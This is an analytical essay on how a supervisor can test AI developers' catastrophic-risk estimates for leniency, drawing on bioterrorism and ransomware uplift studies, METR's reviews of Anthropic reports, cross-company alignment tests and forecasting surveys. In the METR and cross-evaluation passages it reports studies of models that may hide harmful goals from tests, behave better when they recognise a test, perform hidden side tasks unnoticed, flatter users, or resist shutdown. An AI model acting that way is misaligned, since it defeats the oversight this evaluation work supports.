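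For one ransomware scenario, nine human experts estimated how the risk factors would change as AI got better at security tasks. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also simulated five experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. If all three quantities were 70% lower, expected damage would be 37 times lower even with identical probabilities. The human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were in places more than ten times higher than the simulated ones.

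Some low estimates came from the way the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. Where a factor had no natural upper limit, the researchers calculated its average as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

An expert who thinks 10 attacks are most likely, but anything from 1 to 100 is possible, has an average estimate of 23.5. An expert with the same most likely figure but a range of 5 to 20 has an average estimate of 10.8. The simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which helped produce an apparent fall in risk in two of the nine scenarios. A supervisor who compared only best guesses would miss this effect. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

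*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models attacks by individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. It uses six factors, from the number of people with relevant training to the deaths in an epidemic. Righetti considered a future AI without safeguards that let a further 10 in 100 science graduates succeed at the laboratory work and also helped with planning. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) also gave their own values.

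| With the future AI | Righetti | Median specialist | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People capable of making a virus | 981,000 | 350,000 | 2.8 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic per million capable people | 1.07% | 1.71% | 0.6 |
| Expected deaths per epidemic | 1.33 million | 1.17 million | 1.1 |
| Expected deaths a year | 14,000 | 7,000 | 2.0 |

The two middle rows are rough because they come from dividing one published estimate by another. They still show that the disagreement about how many people would be capable is larger than the twofold gap in the totals. The specialists' view that each capable person is more dangerous partly offsets that disagreement.

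The gap is wider for the deaths that AI would add. Without the future AI, Righetti expected 2,000 deaths a year and the median specialist 5,000. Subtracting these from the estimates with AI gives 12,000 added deaths for Righetti and 2,000 for the specialists, a factor of six. Assessors who roughly agree on the total risk can therefore disagree about how much of it comes from AI.

The reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning first, which probably pulled their answers towards his. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a larger survey, avoided this by not showing respondents his estimates, but those respondents also had less information. Even among Righetti's reviewers, some 90% ranges for the same factor did not overlap.

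### Assumptions built into the formula

Swapping factors cannot reveal an assumption that both developers share, or one that the formula leaves out. The formula for Developers A and B keeps the number of attempts at 10 no matter how much the model helps. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) also assumes a fixed number of attempts a year. Righetti instead doubled the share of science graduates who would try, reasoning that an easier task attracts more people.

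If Developer B's model doubled attempts, 20 attempts with a 3% chance of success would give 0.6 successes a year, compared with 0.1 without the model. At 5,000 deaths per success, the added harm would be 2,500 deaths a year instead of 1,000. A developer can therefore lower its estimate considerably through its choice of formula, even when every input looks reasonable. The supervisor should compare the formulas before she swaps anything.

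She should also ask for the result under other baselines. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates the harm that a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview would add through cyber attacks, using baseline harms of $100 billion, $500 billion and $1,000 billion. A developer could not find out which of the three is right by testing the model.

Developers who won't publish numbers could at least rate each part of a risk separately in words. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) does this for catastrophic terrorism. Where AI passes on technical know-how, it rates a rise in attempts as unlikely, a rise in the success rate as highly likely and a rise in severity as a realistic possibility. These terms come from a scale used in British intelligence assessments, which assigns each a range of probabilities. Two developers who both call a risk "low" could use such ratings to find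 out that one expects few attempts and the other expects most attempts to fail.

### Letting outsiders go through the evidence

Splitting an estimate shows where developers differ, but judging their reasons requires someone to examine the evidence. In its reviews of several of Anthropic's risk reports, METR grades each important claim on whether Anthropic presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether METR agrees with it. METR can agree with a claim even if it finds the reasoning weak.

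That is largely what happened with Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning harmful actions that the model might take on its own. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". But METR was uncertain about one of the four main supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests. It had two major objections:

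- The model may behave better when it recognises a test, which would weaken the evidence of its good behaviour.
- Anthropic had little evidence to show how capable the model was at most. It relied mainly on a small staff survey.

METR also said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic didn't have this evidence when it released the model. A supervisor who waits for the outcome before judging the reasons will tend to be too forgiving.

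The review also found an error in the other direction. Anthropic had reported that the model was much better than earlier ones at carrying out hidden side tasks without attracting attention. It later told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about hidden side tasks but slightly more worried that other experiments contained errors.

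After the 2025 pilot of these reports, Anthropic said it largely agreed with METR and with its own internal reviewers but did not endorse every concern they raised. It thought more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but it published without waiting for that.

Reviews like these have limits as evidence of leniency. METR dropped or downgraded some objections after private correspondence, and readers of Anthropic's report can't see the information that changed METR's mind. Anthropic could also have vetoed METR's review, published in May, of its February 2026 report on automated research, though a veto would have been hard to hide because METR was free to tell people that a review was under way.

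Corrections can hide a problem too. METR published two versions of the May review, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. The original lists a significant issue with the way Anthropic presented its evidence, and the updated version lists none. METR tells readers to use the original, and a supervisor checking for leniency should too, because it covers what the developer wrote before anyone objected.

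### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Rivals can also do the checking. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI (2025) and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on the same day in August. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, the tests covered GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. Both companies eased some external safeguards for the tests.

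*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and the ability to undermine safety checks. It reports that o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well overall as Anthropic's own models, or better. This is more credible than the same praise from OpenAI would have been, since Anthropic had nothing to gain from it. But Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more often willing to help with misuse.

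The exercise comes close to having rivals rate each other's models, but neither company estimated the risk from the other's models. They tested how the models behave, which affects likelihood, but not how much the models help a novice. A company's models may also do well on its own tests because it had those tests in mind during training. To check for this, a supervisor would want both companies to run both sets of tests on all six models under the same settings. If each company's models did best on its own tests, she would know that the choice of test had favoured them, but not whether anyone had intended it.

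### Making forecasters argue

Longer discussion might bring the two sides to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this after finding large differences between specialists and generalist forecasters in its 2022 forecasting tournament. In April and May 2023, it brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and it described the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

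The concerned group, all specialists, had a median forecast of 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, had a median of 0.12%, about 167 times lower. Neither group moved substantially towards the other over the two months.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. Each question had to have an answer by 2030. A typical one was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. In a worked example that accompanies the Forecasting Research Institute's data, a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% and the chance of a deadly cyber attack before 2030 at 15%. If she would stay at 3% even after an attack, the question is useless as a crux. If she would go up to 10%, the question is useful, and she would also have to go down to about 1.8% if no attack happened,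 because her two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance of an attack, must average 3%.

Resolving one of the best cruxes would be expected to narrow the gap between the concerned group and the sceptics by about one percentage point, or 5% of the gap. The effect on the ratio between their estimates depends on which group moves. If the concerned group's estimate fell from 20% to 19%, it would still be more than 150 times the sceptics' estimate. If the sceptics' estimate rose from 0.12% to 1.12%, the concerned group's would be about 18 times as high.

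The groups were much closer about the long run. The sceptics' median forecast was a 30% chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years, and the concerned group's was 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also points this out. These severe effects include outcomes short of extinction, so the figures don't measure quite the same thing as the extinction forecasts. But part of the gap between the groups evidently concerns how soon things might go wrong. A supervisor who lets developers choose their own time horizons could mistake a difference about timing for disagreement about the danger itself.

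*Why They Disagree* (2025), a separate analysis of debates about AI on a podcast, finds that the two sides differ mainly in their forecasts and their ideas about cause and effect, and less in their values. That should make the disagreement easier to resolve with evidence, but only if the evidence arrives in time.

None of the 22 was estimating a product's risk to get permission to release it. If people without that incentive can differ by a factor of 167, a developer whose estimate is at the low end isn't necessarily being lenient. Narrower questions may produce less spread, as Righetti's did, although his reviewers had seen his answers.

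Cruxes can still help test whether a developer believes its own estimate. Suppose Developer A expects 40 added deaths a year, but says it would raise that estimate to 200 if a trial showed an uplift of 3. It thinks there is a 20% chance of such a result, and it would otherwise stay at 40. These answers imply an estimate of 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 40 = 72, so the reported 40 is too low given the developer's own beliefs. The supervisor can point this out without knowing the true risk. If the developer replies that 40 was its most likely figure and not its average, the supervisor should ask for the average.

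She can also keep the developer's answers until the trial is over. If the trial finds an uplift of 3 and the developer gives a new reason to stay at 40, she has learned something about how the developer treats unwelcome evidence.

### Which way the judgment calls fall

Any risk estimate depends on many small decisions, such as which test to count or which expert to believe. If a developer has no preference about the result, some of these decisions should raise the estimate and others should lower it. A supervisor can list the decisions and count how many raised the estimate and how many lowered it.

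Suppose an estimate depends on ten independent modelling calls, each as likely to lower it as to raise it. Of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, one has all ten calls lowering the estimate and ten have exactly nine lowering it. So nine or more would lower it by chance 11 times in 1,024, or about 1% of the time.

The weak point is independence. A developer who believes that terrorists rarely want help from AI will assume few attempts, a small increase in attempts after release and little need for extra safeguards. These look like three calls, but they follow from one belief, which may be defensible. Even a little dependence changes the result a lot:

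| How the ten calls are related | Chance that nine or more lower the estimate |
|---|---|
| All independent | 1% |
| Five pairs, with both calls in a pair going the same way | 3% |
| Two groups of five | 25% |
| All ten follow from one belief | 50% |

The test can also miss leniency. A developer that picks the lower option 70% of the time will reach nine out of ten in only about 15% of cases. If a supervisor applies the test to six honest developers, there is a 6% chance that at least one of them fails.

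Counting how many calls raise or lower an estimate also ignores the size of each change. Nine calls that each lower an estimate by 2% reduce it by 17% in total. If a tenth call raises it by 50%, the final estimate is 25% higher than it would have been without the ten calls.

Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 shows how hard the test is to apply. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and the original version of the same review describe five choices that could have made the risk look lower:

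- The title and opening line told employees that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached a stricter safety level.
- A heading asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.
- The lowest answer available was a chance below 50%.
- Anthropic followed up only with the five employees whose answers implied more risk.
- It counted a missing answer from one of the five as a no.

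If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance, they would all have chosen the survey's lowest answer.

As with the bank that made five choices, five independent calls would all lower the estimate by chance only about 3% of the time. But the same person probably wrote the title and the heading for the same purpose, so those two calls were probably not independent. METR was also looking for weaknesses in an argument that risk was low, so its list was likely to contain mostly errors in that direction. It saw no sign that the follow-ups had put strong pressure on employees, though it had only summaries of them. Anthropic's explanation was that the five employees had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The pattern is a good reason to repeat the survey with neutral wording, but it is weak evidence that anyone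 at Anthropic wanted a particular answer.

To use the test properly, a supervisor would need better records than this. For each call, the developer would have to write down the options it considered, the effect of each on the estimate, who decided, when and why. The records should also include the analyses the developer ran and dropped, and both the original and the corrected survey answers. With the names and reasons, the supervisor could group calls that follow from one belief and count each group once.

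Someone without a stake in the estimate should draw up the list of calls. A developer that knew about the test could make the count look balanced by adding a few trivial decisions that raise the estimate by a fraction of a percent. The supervisor could guard against this by counting only calls that change the estimate by more than, say, 10%, but she would then have fewer calls to count, so a one-sided result would more often be due to chance.
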